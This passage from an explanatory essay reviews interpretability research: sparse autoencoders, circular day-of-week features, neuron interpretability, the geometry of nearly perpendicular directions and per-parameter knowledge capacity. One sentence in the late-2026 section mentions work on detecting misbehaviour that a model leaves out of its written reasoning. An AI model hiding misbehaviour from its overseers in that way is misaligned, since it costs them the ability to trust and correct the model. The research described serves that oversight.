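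Marks is right that this task is an indirect test. A more direct test uses artificial data whose true features researchers know. On such data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

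Researchers have also questioned whether a feature has to be a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped similar autoencoder directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, in calendar order. They argue that the circle is one two-dimensional feature because it cannot be split into two features that are independent or never occur together. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to calculate with days. The researchers keep the idea of superposition but allow the nearly perpendicular parts to be planes as well as single directions.

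In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the vector around the circle in an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. These results fit seven separate states arranged in a circle better than a continuous scale.

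A gate like Sanderson's could still pick out a single day in this arrangement. If the seven days are evenly spaced and have length one, a row pointing towards Monday has a dot product of 1 with Monday and 0.62 with Tuesday and Sunday. A bias of −0.62 would leave only Monday, but the signal would be much weaker than with perpendicular directions.

### Where the tools stand in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them in June as "a valuable tool". However, complete decomposition is no longer the Anthropic team's main focus. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now prefers research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

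*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool. One language model describes an internal vector in words, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used these autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a plausible description can still be wrong.

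Other researchers now question whether neurons were as unreadable as the superposition hypothesis implied. The best-known mixed neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata blames such mixtures on design problems in that model and on weak tools for studying it. In a model with an improved design but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

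Bricken and colleagues had already found that neurons can have mixed meanings without superposition. In their example, one on-off neuron helps predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with its own correct token. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron responds to only one context, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it responds to two. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, so a mixed neuron alone is not evidence of superposition.

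Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that MLP neurons in language models are predictable and have concise descriptions, although some have several modes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite a companion study's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to a vector at once. They also say that models store facts across many neurons in an interpretable way. In their own tests, single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

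If these November results hold up, neurons are more useful for studying facts than Sanderson's summary suggests, but individual facts still don't have dedicated neurons. Even if neurons are readable, the embedding vectors could still use superposition.

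## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit, and what that says about capacity

Superposition in the embedding vectors requires a space that fits far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Three-dimensional space has room for hardly any extra directions. To show that high-dimensional space is different, Sanderson ran a short Python script in the video. It started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions and repeatedly nudged them to make the pairs more perpendicular. The final plot seemed to show that the angle between every pair was between 89 and 91 degrees.

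The plot was misleading because, as Sanderson and Sun explain in their correction, a few pairs of vectors had dot products near 1 or −1, meaning they were almost parallel or opposite, and these pairs went unnoticed at the edges of the plot. They attribute the error to "a bad cost function" and suggest that 100 dimensions are too few for such a narrow range. They mention 100,000 vectors, but the demonstration had 10,000. A short proof shows that the result is impossible for 10,000 too.

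### Why the result was impossible

Let G be the N × N matrix of all the dot products among N vectors of length one in n dimensions, where N is larger than n. The overlap of two different vectors is the absolute value of their dot product.

Every diagonal entry of G is 1, so the diagonal adds up to N, and so do the eigenvalues of G. None of these is negative, and at most n differ from zero because the vectors lie in n dimensions. If n numbers add up to N, their squares add up to at least N²/n. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same total as the squares of all the entries of G. Subtracting N for the diagonal leaves at least N²/n − N for the other N(N − 1) entries, so:

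average squared overlap ≥ (N − n) / (n(N − 1))

The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average. For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0099, so some pair has an overlap of at least 0.0995 and is at least 5.7 degrees off perpendicular. By the same reasoning, 100 dimensions can hold at most 103 vectors if every pair must be 89 to 91 degrees apart, and at most 412 if the range is 85 to 95 degrees. The true maximums may be lower.

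Random vectors have an average squared overlap of 1/n, here 0.0100, which is already almost the minimum. Nudging them can move overlap from some pairs to others but can hardly reduce the total. If most pairs come within one degree of perpendicular, the rest must have large overlaps. Even if their overlaps were 1, these remaining pairs would have to make up about 0.96% of the total, or some 480,000 of the 50 million pairs.

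### How the cost function went wrong

An extreme case shows why an optimiser might produce such pairs. Take 100 perpendicular directions and stack 100 vectors along each. Every vector is then parallel to 99 others and perpendicular to the remaining 9,900. Whether this counts as better than a random arrangement depends on how the cost function treats large overlaps:

| Cost of an overlap x | Average for random vectors | Average for 100 bundles |
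|---|---|---|
| x | 0.080 | 0.0099 |
| x² | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| x⁴ | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |

A linear penalty on overlap is much lower for the bundles than for directions with many small overlaps, and a squared penalty is almost the same for both. Only higher powers penalise a few large overlaps more than many small ones.

An online note, *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, contains code with the same numbers of vectors and dimensions. It links to the video but gives no source for the code. The code uses a linear loss, which adds up the part of each overlap above 0.01. The loss per pair is 0.0098 for the bundles and about 0.070 for random vectors. Some parallel pairs could be missing from the code's plot, because rounding can push their dot product just above 1, where the angle is undefined.

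Partly because of the video, Luisto (2025) also tried optimising the vectors in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, but used a penalty that rises steeply as two vectors approach each other. In the best attempt with 8,000 vectors in 128 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two vectors was still 0.2455, or about 14 degrees off perpendicular. Sanderson's demonstration had more vectors and fewer dimensions, so a corrected version would probably do no better.

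### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

Sanderson's general claim is still correct. For any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. He presents this as a consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is about compressing data. In the version that Luisto uses, a linear map can bring k points from any number of dimensions down to n dimensions and change every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, as long as:

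n > 8 ln(k) / ε²

To get nearly perpendicular vectors, apply the map to N perpendicular vectors of length one and to the origin. Each vector keeps roughly its length, because its distance from the origin hardly changes. The squared distance between any two of them stays close to 2, so their dot product stays close to zero. More exactly, the cosine of the angle between them is at most 2ε/(1 − ε) in absolute value. Solving the condition for the number of vectors gives:

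N < exp(nε²/8) − 1

With ε fixed, each additional dimension multiplies the exponential by the same factor. But that factor is barely above 1 when ε is small, so the guarantee is very weak at the size of ordinary models. Luisto calculates that in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the lemma guarantees only 13 vectors, even with overlaps of up to one third allowed. With overlaps limited to 0.1, the lemma first guarantees more vectors than dimensions at 29,748 dimensions. These figures are slightly generous, since the conversion above gives 6 vectors and about 37,000 dimensions.

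The lemma guarantees so little because it must preserve the distances within any set of points, which is much harder than finding one convenient set of directions. Luisto found 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, about ten times as many vectors as dimensions, with no overlap above 0.0823. All their angles lie between 85 and 95 degrees.

### Checking Nick Yoder's figures

The correction also lists estimates from a viewer, Nick Yoder. He estimates that GPT-3's 12,288-dimensional space can fit well over 40 billion vectors, and probably more than 10¹⁷, with every pair between 85 and 95 degrees apart. One way to check this is to draw vectors at random.

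*There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* gives a short proof using random n-dimensional vectors whose entries are all +1/√n or −1/√n. The chance that the dot product of two of them exceeds ε is at most exp(−nε²/2). With up to exp(nε²/4) vectors, the chance that any pair exceeds ε is below one, so there must be a set in which no pair does. The argument also works if the dot products must stay above −ε.

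The exact distribution gives a better figure. Overlaps of random vectors in GPT-3's space are typically about 1/√12,288, or 0.009. The limit at 85 degrees is 0.087, more than nine times as large, and a random pair exceeds it with probability p ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻²². Among 74 billion random vectors, about one pair would exceed it. We can get a larger set by drawing 1/p vectors and removing one from each pair that exceeds the limit, which leaves at least half of them on average.

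| Method, for 12,288 dimensions and 85 to 95 degrees | Vectors guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as stated above | 13 |
| One axis per dimension | 12,288 |
| Random draw, short proof | 14 billion |
| Random draw, exact distribution | 74 billion |
| Random draw, failures removed | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

Both of Yoder's figures for GPT-3 therefore hold. His figures for 116,000 dimensions, a googol (10¹⁰⁰) and probably more than 10¹⁶⁰, also hold, because the last method gives about 10¹⁹³. Sanderson and Sun call that width "within reason" for GPT-4 and later models, but OpenAI has not disclosed the actual width. The widest model in Luisto's lists, Google's PaLM, has 18,432 dimensions.

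Yoder also estimates that a range of 89 to 91 degrees becomes interesting only above 250,000 dimensions. That threshold is too high, because a plain random draw in 250,000 dimensions already gives about 870 million vectors. Discarding randomly drawn vectors that form angles outside the range guarantees more vectors than dimensions from about 66,000 dimensions up.

Carefully arranged vectors do even better. In 4,096 dimensions, take the 4,096 axes and add 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors whose entries are all +1/64 or −1/64 (the columns of a scaled Hadamard matrix). Any vector from the first set has a dot product of ±1/64 with any from the second, which puts them 0.9 degrees off perpendicular. A construction from coding theory, based on Kerdock codes, extends this to 2,049 sets, or 8.4 million vectors. GPT-3's space splits into three perpendicular blocks of 4,096 dimensions, so it has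 room for 25 million directions that are all within one degree of perpendicular to each other. Training might not find such an orderly arrangement, but the geometry allows it in far fewer than 250,000 dimensions.

### What trained embeddings look like

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the angles between token embeddings in dozens of open models. He estimated each model's tolerance for overlap as the average cosine between embeddings plus two standard deviations. The models fall into two groups. The tolerance is above 0.2 in the first group, which is mostly smaller models, so their embeddings are not nearly perpendicular. It is below 0.1 in the second group.

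For Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the tolerance is 0.0645. Guha's version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound allows about 8 directions at that tolerance, and a version fitted to random vectors allows 277, but the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. He concludes that training packs directions far more efficiently than chance.

The comparison is uneven because the bound limits the overlap of every pair, while a threshold of two standard deviations leaves some pairs above it. On Guha's measure, any large set of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score about 2/√4,096, or 0.031, so Llama's embeddings are less perpendicular than random ones. Guha also finds that wider models in the second group tend to have lower tolerances, but random vectors would show the same trend.

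His experiment with optimised vectors is more useful. Guha used a very high power of the overlap as the cost, which avoids the error in Sanderson's script, and fitted a formula to the results:

N ≈ n · exp(nε²/1.293)

The formula predicts the largest overlap in sets of up to 32,000 vectors with an average error of 7.9%. Extrapolating to larger sets is much less certain. For Llama 2 7B, the formula gives about 2 billion directions, while a version with more fitted parameters gives 40 million, although both fit the measured sets well. Guha himself considers the absolute capacities unreliable.

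Embeddings are also an imperfect stand-in for features. The embedding of a token such as "Jordan" can combine several features, and the embeddings of related tokens should overlap. Luisto found an average cosine of 0.27 between token embeddings in the smallest GPT-2, or an angle of about 74 degrees. The features could still be nearly perpendicular, because many tokens could share a common component.

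### From directions to stored facts

Sanderson suggests that the abundance of nearly perpendicular directions might explain why models improve so well with size. According to the lesson, a space with ten times as many dimensions can store "way, way more than 10 times as many ...". The number of available directions does grow that much, but a model also has to use them to store ideas.

As with the Michael Jordan gate, interference limits how many features can be active at once. If s random directions are active at full strength in n dimensions, their combined interference with another direction is typically about √(s/n). In GPT-3's space, that is 0.09 for 100 active features and 0.29 for 1,000. Having more directions to choose from does not reduce this interference.

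Storing a fact also requires parameters, because a direction that represents Michael Jordan does not by itself connect him to basketball. A model with 16-bit parameters can hold at most 16 bits per parameter.

Measured capacities are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. Even models without MLPs stored nearly as much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits added only about 0.3 bits per parameter.

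At 2 bits per parameter, the 24,577 parameters of Sanderson's Michael Jordan neuron could hold about 49,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. His sport, team and shirt number need only a tiny fraction of that. A model that comes close to the measured capacity must therefore share its parameters among many facts, as superposition would allow. But sharing does not make the capacity exponential. The matrices in attention and MLP blocks grow with the square of the width, so making GPT-3 ten times as wide with the same number of layers gives:

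| | GPT-3's width | Ten times the width |
|---|---|---|
| Directions within 85 to 95 degrees (random draw, failures removed) | 10²¹ | 10²⁰⁴ |
| Parameters | 175 billion | about 17 trillion |
| Knowledge at 2 bits per parameter | 350 billion bits | about 35 trillion bits |

The knowledge grows about a hundredfold, in step with the parameters. This agrees with the lesson's claim of more than tenfold growth, but the growth comes from the size of the matrices, not from the exponential supply of directions.

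Similar limits apply to the features that an MLP can compute. The lesson suggests that the roughly 50,000 neurons in each GPT-3 block could probe for orders of magnitude more features than that. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* supports the basic idea with constructions in which one MLP layer computes many yes-or-no functions of features while both inputs and outputs stay in superposition. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of such tasks, including AND gates like Sanderson's, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Ten times as many neurons raise this limit by slightly less than 100 times. Representing m features without computing anything from them can take as few as log m neurons, so the exponential advantage applies only to representation.

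Superposition could still help explain scaling in another way. When there are many more features than dimensions, the minimum average squared overlap from the proof above is close to 1/n, so a model ten times as wide could represent the same features with a tenth of the squared interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* with a version of the toy network from Elhage and colleagues. When they trained it to use strong superposition, its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n for many different distributions of feature frequencies. With weak superposition, the error followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did too.

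They also found that the output directions for tokens in several families of open language models overlap as strong superposition predicts, and that the models' loss falls roughly as 1/n after subtracting a part that doesn't depend on width. This supports Sanderson's suggestion better than the count of directions does, but the evidence is still indirect because wider models in these families usually also have more layers and parameters, either of which could lower the loss.
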